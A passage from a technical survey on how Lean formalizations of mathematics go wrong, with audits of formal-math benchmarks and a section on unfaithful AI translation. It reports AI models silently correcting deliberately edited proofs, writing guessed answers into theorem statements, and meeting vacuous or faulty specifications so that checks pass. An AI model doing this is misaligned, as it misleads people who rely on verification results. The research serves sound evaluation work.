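The opposite can happen too. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. One of their examples, from the collection FormalMath, compares two sets of numbers. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, the sets are

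M = {2, 5, 10, 17, …},

N = {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …},

and the correct answer is that M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout. When b is 1, 2 or 3, the subtraction b² − 4b stops at 0, so the formula gives 5 each time, where it should give 2, 1 and 2. In Lean, N is therefore {5, 10, 17, …}, which is a proper subset of M. The default has reversed the inclusion, and the formal statement is false.

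### What a failed test means

A statement can fail the test and still be a good theorem. The rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, stated without the assumption c ≠ 0, fails the test, but it includes the ordinary theorem, and the extra case c = 0 is harmless.

An existence claim may be true only because of a junk case. "Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, but x = 0 satisfies it in Lean. A less obvious example is Rolle's theorem, which states that if a function is continuous from a to b, differentiable in between, and equal at the two ends, then its derivative is 0 somewhere in between. In Lean, the conclusion holds even without differentiability. The function must reach a maximum or a minimum somewhere between a and b. If it has a derivative there, the derivative is 0, and if it has none, Lean uses the default value 0. For |x| between −1 and 1, that point is the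 corner. The Lean version is less of a generalization than it appears, because in the new cases it may mean only that the function has a point with no derivative.

A junk value in a theorem's hypothesis makes the theorem cover extra cases. "If f′(x) = 0 for every x, then f is constant" is a standard result about differentiable functions, but in Mathlib the statement is false unless it also assumes that f is differentiable. For example, let f be 0 for negative x and 1 for all other x. Its derivative is 0 everywhere except at x = 0, where f has no derivative and Mathlib assigns the value 0. This f therefore satisfies the hypothesis but isn't constant.

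### Types that change the question

Many changes of meaning involve no junk value, so the domain test won't find them. The type of a variable is a common source. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and "n < 2n" is true for every positive integer but false for 0. Similarly, the smallest positive integer divisible by 2, 3 and 5 is 30, but the smallest such natural number is 0.

Counting from 0 causes similar trouble. Lean's type `Fin n` contains the n numbers from 0 to n − 1, and people often use it to index a list that a textbook numbers from 1 to n. Ammanamanchi and colleagues flag this in a formalization of the inequality

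(Σ aⱼbⱼ)² ≤ (Σ j·aⱼ²)(Σ bⱼ²/j),

where j runs from 1 to n. Suppose that the sums start at 0 with the same weights, and that n = 1. The only weights are then 0 and 1/0, which is also 0 in Lean, so the right side is 0. With a₀ = b₀ = 1 the left side is 1, and the inequality fails.

A list may also contain repetitions that an informal problem implicitly rules out. One olympiad problem is to prove that, given 997 points in a plane, there are at least 1991 different midpoints between pairs of them. An early Lean version in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, let the points coincide. If all 997 are the same point, there is only one midpoint.

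The type also determines what the slash means. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 10/4 is 2, in an example from Lean's documentation, and 1/4 is 0. The domain test doesn't flag this, because 4 isn't zero. One formal problem in the audit is to find the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. But the Lean version doesn't specify that the numbers are real or rational, so Lean treats them as natural numbers. Then 1/2 is 0, and n/9 first exceeds 0 when n = 9. Exponents are even easier to get wrong. If the fourth root of a real number x is written as x^(1/4), Lean normally treats the exponent as a natural number, so the result is x⁰ = 1.

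Surrounding code can change the type of an expression without changing how it looks. Lean's documentation defines a function that subtracts 1 from an integer, then applies it to 3 − 5. The result is −3 because the function takes an integer, so Lean treats 3 and 5 as integers. If they were treated as natural numbers, 3 − 5 would be 0 and the result would be −1.

Addition in the `Fin` types can also surprise people, because it wraps around like the hours on a clock. In `Fin 3`, 2 + 2 is 1. In the discussion Voss opened, Buzzard said people regularly ask why Lean allows this sum. Sonny gives the extreme case in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, using `Fin 1`, whose only element is 0. Every numeral in that type means 0, so 2 + 2 = 5 is a theorem. Lean's kernel and a separate kernel written in Rust both accepted the proof.

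### Brackets, quantifiers and stray variables

A missing pair of brackets can change a sum. In Mathlib,

```
∑ i ∈ Finset.range 3, i + 1
```

means (0 + 1 + 2) + 1 = 4, because the summation sign covers only the `i`. Somebody who wanted 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 should have written `(i + 1)`.

The symbol ∀, "for all", applies to everything to its right. For example, if every element x of a group satisfies x² = 1, then the group is commutative. The hypothesis of this theorem needs brackets, as in "(∀ x, x² = 1) → commutative". Without them, the statement means that, for each x separately, if x² = 1, then the group is commutative. Every group has an identity element, whose square is 1, so this version implies that all groups are commutative, which is false.

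The order of quantifiers also matters. A function f is continuous at a if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of f(a) whenever x is within δ of a. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the reversed order, "there is a δ such that for every ε", as a typical error. One δ then has to work for every ε, however small, so f(x) must equal f(a) whenever x is within δ of a, and the formal statement means that f is constant near a.

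Using an implication arrow in place of "and" can make an existence claim trivial. "Some odd number is perfect" means that there is an n that is both odd and perfect. If someone formalizes it as "there is an n such that if n is odd, then n is perfect", n = 2 proves the statement, because 2 isn't odd and an implication with a false hypothesis is true.

A typing error can also introduce a new variable. Suppose that somebody wants to state that every prime is at least 2:

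```
theorem two_le (p : ℕ) (hp : Nat.Prime q) : 2 ≤ p
```

The `q` should be a `p`. Lean by default adds an undeclared variable like this one to the theorem as a hidden parameter instead of reporting it, according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues. The theorem then states that if any number q is prime, every number p is at least 2, which is false for p = 0. The code still compiles, so the mistake may surface only when someone tries to prove the statement and finds it trivial or impossible. Julian Berman noted in Voss's discussion that code editors can display the added variables as hints, which helps people who know to look for them.

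### Definitions behind familiar names

A reader who has checked the types and brackets still has to check what the words mean. For example, mathlib's *Product of pseudometric spaces* defines the distance between two tuples as the largest of the distances between their coordinates. The norm, or length, of the pair (3, 4) is therefore 4, not 5. A note on the mathlib code change *chore(topology,analysis): make the sup metric and norm computable* calls this "a common source of confusion".

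With this norm, the unit ball in the plane is the square of points (x, y) with |x| and |y| both at most 1. Its area is 4, whereas a disc of radius 1 has area π. Theorems about distances change too. Ordinary plane geometry allows at most three points to be the same distance from one another, but under Mathlib's default distance the four corners of a unit square all are, because the diagonals also have length 1. Mathlib has a separate type, `EuclideanSpace`, for the usual distance, so a geometry problem stated with plain pairs of real numbers may use the wrong distance.

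Some library definitions are broader than the textbook's. One exercise in the audit is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime factor p of 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is, roughly, a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p, and "normal" is a symmetry condition. Textbooks define Sylow subgroups only for primes, but Mathlib's definition accepts any natural number p, and the Lean version of the exercise didn't require p to be prime. For p = 1, the subgroup containing only the identity qualifies, and it is normal in every group, so the Lean statement is trivially true for groups of any size.

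Mathlib's general definition of "prime", applied to the integers, includes −2 and −3, so "2 is the only even prime" becomes false. Its definition of "ring" is narrower than some textbooks' because it requires a multiplicative identity. The even integers have none, so a Mathlib theorem about all rings doesn't cover them, although a textbook's version might.

Definitions written for a single project deserve more suspicion, since fewer people have used them. One of Sonny's files defines primes without requiring them to be at least 2, and proves that 1 is prime. Authors also write placeholders so that unfinished code compiles. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a Lean formalization of an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis and invited feedback. Michael Rothgang found code that defined the zeta function as 0 for every input and a related factor, χ, as 1. González answered that the current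 version had replaced these placeholders, but Johan Commelin pointed to a file in that version and wrote that it should be very easy to prove the hypothesis false from its definitions. If zeta is 0 everywhere, every complex number is a zero, including those that the hypothesis excludes.

Sometimes a formal statement uses genuine definitions but makes a different claim from the one advertised. David Loeffler reviewed the final claim in code that Logan (2025) posted in *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The claim was that certain numbers on the critical line are zeros of the zeta function. It did not rule out nontrivial zeros anywhere else, as the hypothesis does. Joshua Grosso found that, in a later version, the theorem named as proving the hypothesis had the statement `True`.

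### Hypotheses that contradict each other

An early CombiBench problem shows how a harmless-looking definition can make a statement vacuous. The original problem, from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, concerns an infinite periodic word W in the letters a and b, whose minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ for some positive integer n. A finite, nonempty word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words.

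Slightly simplified, the Lean version expressed the conditions on the period like this:

```
(hN  : 2 ^ n < N)
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

The last two lines require N to be a period of W and no smaller natural number to be one. This seems to be what "minimal period" means, but no word can meet the requirement when N is positive. The natural numbers include 0, and in Mathlib a word has period 0 if shifting it by 0 places leaves it unchanged, which is true of every word. Here N is greater than 2ⁿ, so the third line applies to N′ = 0 and requires that W not have period 0.

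Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem was true regardless of its conclusion about ubiquitous words. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a proof by an AI model that derives the contradiction in a few lines and never uses the definition of "ubiquitous". Requiring 0 < N′ < N fixes the mistake, and CombiBench has since corrected the problem. A human reader could easily miss the mistake, because nobody counts 0 as a period.

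Zero also causes a problem in a FormalMath exercise about a sequence a₁, a₂, and so on. The hypothesis is that, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that n divides aₙ. According to the audit, the Lean version lets n be 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, so no sequence satisfies it and the statement is vacuous.

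One way to rule out a contradiction is to find an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. For the olympiad problem, the word that repeats aab should qualify, with n = 1 and N = 3. Anyone who tried to confirm this in Lean would get stuck at N′ = 0 and discover the error.

The example used to show that the hypotheses can be satisfied should be a typical one, though. Another problem in the audit has positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ arranged in a circle, so that the term after aₙ is a₁ again. The Lean version numbers the terms from 0 to n and requires the whole list to increase strictly, including the last term, which must also equal the first. Only a list with a single term meets both conditions, so the hypotheses can be satisfied, but the theorem is vacuous in every case of interest.

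### When the displayed text misleads

All of these checks assume that readers can trust the text they are reading. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) asked what it would take to believe a hypothetical machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He split the problem into two questions. "Is it a theorem?" is a formal question that a simple, independent proof checker can answer. "What theorem is it?" is an informal question, and a person has to answer it by reading the statement, the assumptions and every definition the statement depends on.

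Pollack then pointed out that people often overlook the difference between the string of characters they read and the abstract tree that other software builds from it for the checker. A reader who doesn't understand how the two are related has no reason to believe anything the checker reports, however reliable its kernel. Pollack accepted that elaborate notation helps people write proofs, but he wanted every system to also have an official syntax with simple rules for reading and printing it.

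*Pollack-inconsistency* (Wiedijk, 2012) names the resulting failure after Pollack. A system is Pollack-consistent if it correctly reads back the formulas it prints. If it prints a formula that would mean something else when typed in again, the user may believe the system has proved something it hasn't.

Lean can display different expressions as identical text. It finds the meaning of a symbol such as `dist`, for distance, by looking up an instance, a record that supplies the operation for a given type. Voss gave an example in which a theorem's hypotheses include a second, arbitrary distance on the real numbers, in addition to Mathlib's own. The two sides of the goal use different distances, and nothing guarantees that they agree, but Lean displays the goal as `dist 0 1 = dist 0 1`. If someone typed that text back in, Lean would use the same distance on both sides, and the goal would be trivial.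 Similarly, Sabbir Rahman had the equation y³ = 10 both as a known fact and as the goal, but could not use the fact to prove the goal because one exponent was a natural number and the other a real number.

In both cases Lean stops the user, so they at least learn that something is wrong. Miller advised trying to prove the goal with `rfl`, the command for things that are equal by definition, because its error message shows how the two distances differ. Terence Tao, who has also run into the problem, recommended hovering over the terms to see which instances they use, sometimes two or three levels down.

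Reading printed output back into the system is still not a complete test. In an exchange with Kubota on the Isabelle mailing list, Mark Adams, who develops the proof assistant HOL Zero, observed that a system could print "true" as "false" and also read "false" as "true". Every formula would be read back correctly, but the reader would still misunderstand it. One of Sonny's files does something similar by defining a local instance for the natural numbers in which + adds an extra 1, then proving 2 + 2 = 5. Copying that line back into the file produces the same theorem, and the proof uses no axioms. Only someone who asks Lean which addition the plus sign stands for will see the trick.

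## What audits of formal benchmarks found

Several of the faulty statements in the last section come from benchmarks, the problem collections on which researchers test AI provers and translators. A typical benchmark problem has an informal statement and a Lean version of it. The prover receives the Lean version and the kernel checks its proof, so nobody has to grade the answers, but errors in the Lean statements make the score less reliable. Four audits from 2025 and 2026 reported that about 4% to 56% of the statements they examined were faulty. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted.

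### Four definitions of a defect

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran the broadest audit. They examined five benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench) using static checkers, which are programs that inspect formal statements for known hazards. Other groups have ported and repaired some of these benchmarks, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 problems in total. A "finding" in this audit is anything the checkers flag, such as a division whose denominator they cannot prove to be nonzero. Some findings come with a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample.

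*Ground False*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, focuses on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises. It counts a Lean statement as faulty if the statement is false or differs in meaning from the exercise. Its team produced a corrected version by combining human review, provability checks in Lean, and a language model that judged faithfulness.

miniF2F is a set of 488 problems, mostly from school competitions. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared its Lean statements with what a contestant would have to prove. They therefore counted simplifications as well as errors. One problem gives √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) = 9 and asks for x, which is 72. The Lean version asked only for a proof that 9 = √(x + 9), which is true but stops short of the answer.

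The last audit examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification, which formally states what the program must do. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI agents attempt the tasks and report any reference that contradicted its description or test cases. When the description was ambiguous and the reference followed one defensible reading, they recorded a mismatch rather than a defect. CLEVER's creators reviewed all the reported defects and accepted every one.

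| Audit | Material | Counted as faulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | 10,318 problems in 13 overlapping variants | A certified counterexample, contradiction or improper axiom | 398 findings |
| *Ground False* | 367 ProofNet statements | False, or otherwise unfaithful | 204 (56%) |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 488 miniF2F problems | Any discrepancy with the informal problem | More than half |
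| Sosso and colleagues | 161 CLEVER specifications | Contradicts the description or test cases | 80 (50%) |

The second and third rows have similar fault rates, but the rates differ widely when only false or unprovable statements are counted. Of the 204 faulty ProofNet statements, 104 are false, which is 28% of the benchmark. In miniF2F, Ospanov and colleagues found only 16 statements that nobody could prove, or 3%. Most of miniF2F's faulty statements were true but differed in meaning from the original problems.

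The share of unfaithful statements also varies between benchmarks when the definition of "unfaithful" stays fixed. *Ground False* applied its procedure to six other benchmarks and found shares ranging from 4.8% to 60.0%. It attributes the differences mainly to how carefully people built each benchmark.

A formal statement can also be false because it faithfully translates a source that is wrong. One ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The left side should be u + x√3. For example, the solution x = 1, y = 4 has u = 2, so the corrected left side is 2 + √3, which is the right side for n = 1. The original left side is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify this kind of error as maintenance, together with library updates that change what a definition means. Their other two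 classes are fidelity, for mistakes in translation, and evaluation loopholes, for grading software that accepts something other than a valid proof.

### Why 4,833 findings are not 4,833 errors

Ammanamanchi and colleagues report 4,833 findings, about one for every two problems. This ratio is not an error rate. The checkers flag an expression whenever they fail to prove its guard, even though the guard may be there in a form they don't recognize. When the auditors examined 55 ProverBench warnings by hand, 13 were false alarms. One statement can also produce several findings, so ProverBench has 370 findings in 325 problems.

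The variants also overlap. Two of the seven versions of miniF2F contain the same Lean statements, divided differently into training and test sets, and the total includes the 74 findings from each. The total also covers both FormalMath and a 425-problem selection from it.

The 398 certified findings are more solid, but half of them (199) are axioms in ProverBench. An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof. It doesn't belong in a benchmark problem, because a prover could cite it instead of proving anything, but the claim may still be true. The auditors' example states that if a > −1, then −a/(1 + a) > −1, which is correct because the left side equals −1 + 1/(1 + a) and the fraction 1/(1 + a) is positive. In their summary for lay readers, Ammanamanchi and colleagues call nearly four hundred problems "genuinely broken", which overstates the result, given the axioms and the duplicates.

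The count is far too low in another respect. The checkers found counterexamples to 5 of the 371 statements in the original ProofNet, while *Ground False* reports 104 false statements among 367. The two teams may have used different ports of the benchmark, but that could hardly explain a twentyfold difference. A checker that tries small numbers can refute a carelessly stated claim about integers, but it is unlikely to refute a false statement about groups or metric spaces, and it cannot detect a true statement that differs from the problem it was meant to formalize.

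Strong provers can find errors that simple checkers miss, because they can prove that a statement is false. *Maestro* (2026) reports that its system of cooperating AI agents disproved 22 benchmark problems in Lean: eleven in NTP4VC (a collection of claims from software verification), six in FATE-X, two each in PutnamBench and arXivLean, and one in Lean-IMO-Bench. The maintainers of arXivLean removed both of its disproved problems, one of which was already wrong in the paper it came from.

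One of the PutnamBench errors combines a missing pair of brackets with a junk value. The problem concerns a power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, with f(2/3) = 3/2, and asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean version ends in

```
Irrational (f 1/2)
```

Lean applies functions before it divides, so the expression means f(1)/2 rather than f(1/2). f(1) is the sum of the coefficients. If finitely many of them are 1, the sum is a whole number. If infinitely many are, the sum diverges and Mathlib sets it to 0. Either way, f(1)/2 is rational, so the formal statement is false.

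### Which defects make a problem easier

A theorem typically has the form "if H, then C". Omitting part of the conclusion C gives the prover less to show. Omitting part of the hypotheses H gives the prover more to show, because C must now hold in more cases, and it may fail in some of them.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues class both kinds of omission as "specification errors" and write that these errors typically make a problem easier. That is true of missing conclusions. In Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants must prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality occurs, but a widely used Lean version requires only the inequality. In Problem 6 from 1981, contestants are given a function f and must find f(4, 1981), but the Lean version requires a rule that relates f(4, y + 1) to f(4, y), which is a step towards the answer.

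For missing hypotheses, the description is usually backwards. In one miniF2F problem, r is a real number with

r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3,

and the task is to show that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. For positive r this is a matter of cubing twice. If s = r^(1/3), then s + 1/s = 3 gives s³ + 1/s³ = 3³ − 3·3 = 18, so r + 1/r = 18, and cubing again gives 18³ − 3·18 = 5778. A negative r causes no trouble in school algebra, because its cube root is negative and the left side of the hypothesis could not be 3.

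For negative numbers, Mathlib's power function returns the real part of a complex root, so (−8)^(1/3) is 1, not −2. For any negative r, r^(1/3) is half the ordinary cube root of −r, which is positive, so some negative values of r, including one near −144, satisfy the hypothesis. But r³ + 1/r³ is negative for every negative r, so it cannot be 5778. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the statement fails. Requiring r ≥ 0 repairs it, as does defining the school version of the cube root.

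Dropping a condition does make the task easier when the condition is part of the conclusion. In the exercise on groups of order 312 from the last section, the solver must find a suitable prime p, and without the word "prime" the number 1 would work. A task is easiest when its hypotheses contradict each other, as in the CombiBench problem about periodic words.

CLEVER's specifications err in the same two directions. Of the 80 faulty ones, 48 misuse Lean, and the most common such mistake, found in 15 problems, is writing "and" instead of "if … then". For example, a program that returns the largest element of a list can be correctly specified by "if the list is nonempty, the result is its largest element". If the specification instead says "the list is nonempty and the result is its largest element", no program can satisfy it, because it is false for the empty list whatever the program returns.

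Missing brackets, in 12 problems, can have the opposite effect. Take the specification

the result has length n ∧ (i < n → entry i is correct).

Lean groups "and" before "if … then", so without the brackets the length requirement becomes part of the condition. The specification then requires correct entries only from results of length n, and a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Most of the remaining faults concern content, including 21 references based on a misreading of the English description.

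Based on the type of fault, Sosso and colleagues judged 17 of the faulty entries to be too weak. The agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs and proved them correct for 13 of those 17, but for only 21 of the other 64. (The total of 81 includes one entry whose specification is sound but relies on a faulty helper function.) CLEVER's fixed code made four tasks infeasible, including two of these 81. Two of the four amounted to open problems when the audit appeared. One was the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly applying a simple rule to any positive whole number eventually gives 1.

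### What the defects did to scores

False statements limit the score a prover can reach. Of the 367 ProofNet statements in *Ground False*, 263 are not false, so even a perfect prover would score at most 72%. False statements also shrink the differences between provers' scores. If one system can prove 80% of the 263 statements and another can prove 60%, their reported scores are 57% and 43%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20.

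Autoformalization benchmarks often grade an AI system's translation by testing whether it is equivalent to a reference translation. If the reference is wrong, a correct translation can fail. Only 163 of ProofNet's references are faithful, so a translator that made no mistakes could score as low as 44%. A wrong translation passes if it contains the same mistake as the reference. It can also pass with a different mistake if both statements are false, because any two false statements are logically equivalent.

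Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, to measure the effect on provers directly. The two provers they tested had solved none of the 20 before the corrections. Afterwards, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Most of the corrected problems were evidently hard, so correcting false statements in a benchmark may not raise scores much. On ProofNet, restoring content that the Lean versions had left out lowered the scores.

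miniF2F shows both effects at once. Ospanov and colleagues released a corrected version in which the Lean statements match the informal ones, and the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the 244 test problems nearly add up. It solved 5 of the 13 problems that had been unprovable. It solved 7 fewer of the 40 that had been somewhat simplified, and 10 fewer of the 45 that had been drastically simplified. That is a net loss of 12, and its overall score fell by 13 problems, from 73.4% to 68.1%. The accounting does not work as well for every prover. Goedel-V2 lost 19 problems overall but only 2 in these three groups.

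In the paper's main experiment, a translator turned each informal problem into a Lean statement, and a prover tried to prove it. A proof earned credit only if the statement matched the original problem. Earlier papers had reported 97% accuracy for the best translator and about 69% for the best prover. If both figures held and the failures were unrelated, the combination should have solved about 67% of the problems. The best result in the paper's abstract is about 36%.

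Most of the gap has two causes. First, the 97% came from an automated judge, whereas people who know Lean accepted about 66% of the same translator's output. Second, the provers were scored on miniF2F's own simplified statements, which were easier to prove than faithful translations of the same problems.

The abstract gives a best score of 70% after the corrections, up from 40%, but those two figures belong to different provers. With the same translator throughout, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B rose from 40.2% to 60.2% and Goedel-V2 from 49.2% to 69.7%, so each prover gained about 20 points. That gain is not due only to removing errors, because the corrected informal problems are also clearer and, in this version, include the answer wherever the Lean statement does. In a second version, which follows the original competitions and withholds the answers, Goedel-V2 reached 61.5%.

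The distortion in CLEVER is larger. To succeed, an AI system must write a specification, prove it equivalent to the reference, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference. The benchmark's original evaluation reported success on 1 of 161 tasks. The Claude agent succeeded on 59, an increase due more to newer models and longer time limits than to the audit. But when Sosso and colleagues let the agent work from its own specifications and left out the four infeasible tasks, it succeeded on 151 of 157, or 96%.

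The 96% figure rests on weaker evidence than the count of faulty references. The CLEVER team confirmed the faults, but the agents judged whether their own replacement specifications were valid, and the auditors then inspected those judgments. The official score still seems unlikely to measure ability when half of the references are wrong. Of the 104 programs that the Claude agent proved correct against CLEVER's references, 34 satisfied a faulty reference.

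CLEVER's equivalence test counts two specifications as equivalent if the programs that meet one on all inputs are exactly those that meet the other. The test is flawed because any two specifications that no program can meet will pass, whatever their content. The Claude agent proved two equivalences that held only for this reason.

### Mistakes by the auditors

Auditors make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues open their list of faulty statements with Exercise 3.8 from Axler's linear algebra textbook. It supposes that V is a finite-dimensional vector space and that T is a linear map from V to W. The task is to find a subspace U of V that meets the null space of T only in 0 and satisfies

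range T = {Tu : u ∈ U}.

The Lean version in ProofNet omits "finite-dimensional", and the auditors call this hypothesis essential for the result.

The Lean statement is a true generalization of Axler's exercise. To prove it, take a basis of the null space of T, extend it to a basis of V, and let U be the span of the added vectors. Then U meets the null space only in 0, and every v in V is a sum u + n with u in U and Tn = 0. Hence Tv = Tu, so T takes the same values on U as on all of V. Such an extension exists in any dimension, though in infinite dimensions the proof uses the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts. For example, if T is differentiation on the infinite-dimensional space of all real polynomials, its null space consists of the constants, and U can be the space of polynomials with no constant term.

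In another example, they object that a Lean version of Problem 2 of the 1962 olympiad fails to specify that √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) is positive, but that version assumes the difference is greater than 1/2, so it must be positive. The informal problem printed beside it has a reversed inequality and is false for x = 1. Their list of Lean hazards also gives the logarithm of every negative number as 0, but in Mathlib log(−2) equals log 2.

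Two of the audits also conflict. Ospanov and colleagues supply a Lean proof for every statement in their corrected miniF2F, but the static checkers report three counterexamples in each of its two versions. A statement cannot have both a valid proof and a valid counterexample, so either the files changed between the audits or one of the reports is wrong.

Some disagreements over labels come from the criterion for equivalence. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 machine translations of ProofNet exercises that people had labelled as equivalent to the original or not. Two later papers revisited those labels. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) re-examines the pairs marked equivalent by checking whether one English sentence could faithfully describe both the translation and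 the reference. Under that rule, "if P then Q" and "P if and only if Q" may count as different even when Lean can prove each from the other. *SemantEq* (2026) tests its own automatic equivalence checker and an older one, BEq+, against both the old and the revised labels. The new checker accepts no wrong translations under either set of labels, while BEq+ accepts 8 under one and 10 under the other.

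Formal statements that people write and review carefully also contain errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that people translated into Lean and reviewed. The team then had AI models search the files for misformalizations and checked the reports by hand. The translators had made a mistake in 11 of the 50 theorems. Another 7 were false as published because the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

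## How AI translators produce unfaithful statements

AI systems translate much faster than the people who formalized the *Annals* theorems, but someone must still compare each result with its source. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) set out in *LEAN-GAP* to translate all 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote's *Abstract Algebra*, a standard graduate textbook, into Lean. Software converted the scanned pages to text, and language models translated the text into Lean statements, both with little human help. Then one mathematician prepared each statement and another compared it with the exercise. This checking took the most time, and the team had finished 430 exercises when the paper appeared.

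The project also compared six AI systems on the whole book. Five wrote each statement in a single attempt, and the best of these, GPT-5, produced at least one statement that compiled for 44.1% of the exercises. The sixth, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also ran on GPT-5 but could read Lean's error messages and try again, and it reached 95.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether each file matched its exercise, and rated only 51.2% of Codex's files faithful. Lee and colleagues did not calibrate this judge against experts, so they use its ratings to compare systems, not as error rates.

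An AI translator typically reads the source, chooses library definitions and number types, writes the statement, compiles it, and repairs whatever Lean rejects. Only compilation involves a mechanical check.

### Reading the source

Textbooks leave out conditions that they expect readers to supply. Dummit and Foote ask for a proof that, for an odd prime p and a positive integer n,

(1 + p)^(p^(n−2)) ≢ 1 (mod pⁿ).

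When n = 1, the exponent p^(n−2) is 1/p, so the exercise makes sense only for n ≥ 2. The first Lean version kept the book's wording, "positive integer". In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers turns 1 − 2 into 0, so the exponent becomes p⁰ = 1. For p = 3, the claim is then that 4 is not congruent to 1 modulo 3, which is false. Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, found this counterexample, and the team changed the condition to n ≥ 2.

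It isn't obvious whether a translator should correct a false statement or translate it literally. Someone building a library would prefer the correction, but someone checking a textbook needs the literal version. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested AI systems on 227 statements from four university textbooks, nine of them false as printed. Two of the nine are about the compactness of a product X × Y and fail when X is empty and Y isn't compact, because the product is then empty and therefore compact. Claude Opus 5.5 added the condition that the spaces are nonempty, while GPT-6 Astra translated the false statements literally.

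When models translate a proof along with its statement, they often make such corrections without being asked. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed one number, symbol or step in an informal text and gave the result to seven models. For example, if a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, an edit might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16, and Lean then rejects the step. The models rarely followed edits to a proof and often restored the original text. Four of the seven were small models trained to find proofs, so some correcting is unsurprising. But someone using such a model to check a proof for mistakes could end up with a verified proof that no longer contains them.

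### Choosing definitions and types

A real library name with an unexpected meaning is more dangerous than an invented one, because Lean reports an invented name as an error. One statement in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues is that a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The textbook's phrase "closed under inverses" presupposes that the inverses exist. An agent running GPT-5.2 translated it using Mathlib's matrix inverse, which returns the zero matrix when no inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix then satisfies every hypothesis but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

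Claude Opus 5.5 made a subtler mistake when translating a formula for the number of commutative groups with n elements, counted up to isomorphism. Its Lean version ranged over all group structures on the type `Fin n`, but Lean compared them using that type's standard multiplication instead of each structure's own. All the structures therefore counted as isomorphic, so the total was always 1, although the correct number for n = 4 is 2.

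Mathematicians make mistakes at this step too. Another exercise in Dummit and Foote asks for a proof that, for a discrete valuation ring R with maximal ideal M and residue field F = R/M, each quotient Mⁿ/Mⁿ⁺¹ is a one-dimensional vector space over F. Codex's version compiled but left out the defining property of a discrete valuation ring. Lee and colleagues wrote a replacement by hand, but it states only that *some* vector-space structure over F on the quotient has dimension 1. This is weaker than the exercise's claim, which is about the structure that comes from multiplication in R. By the axiom of choice, ℝ² is isomorphic to ℝ as an additive group, so even ℝ² has some one-dimensional vector-space structure over ℝ.

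### Writing the statement

A theorem has to assert something, but many problems are questions. One of Dummit and Foote's exercises is to find the order of each element of ℤ/12ℤ. GPT-5 wrote the twelve answers into the theorem, so a prover only has to confirm them.

If a model doesn't know the answer to a problem, it may guess. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani et al., 2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B 300 competition problems, nearly all of them questions, without solutions. According to an AI auditor, 72.6% of the resulting statements contained a guessed answer. Among the guesses in statements that compiled, 46.2% were wrong, which made those statements false. Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained specifically for translation, guessed less often (56.2%), but 70.7% of its guesses were wrong. Telling Qwen not to solve the problems reduced its guessing only to 63.0%. Splitting the work into four stages, with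 separate prompts for restating the goal and writing the Lean code, reduced it to about 1%.

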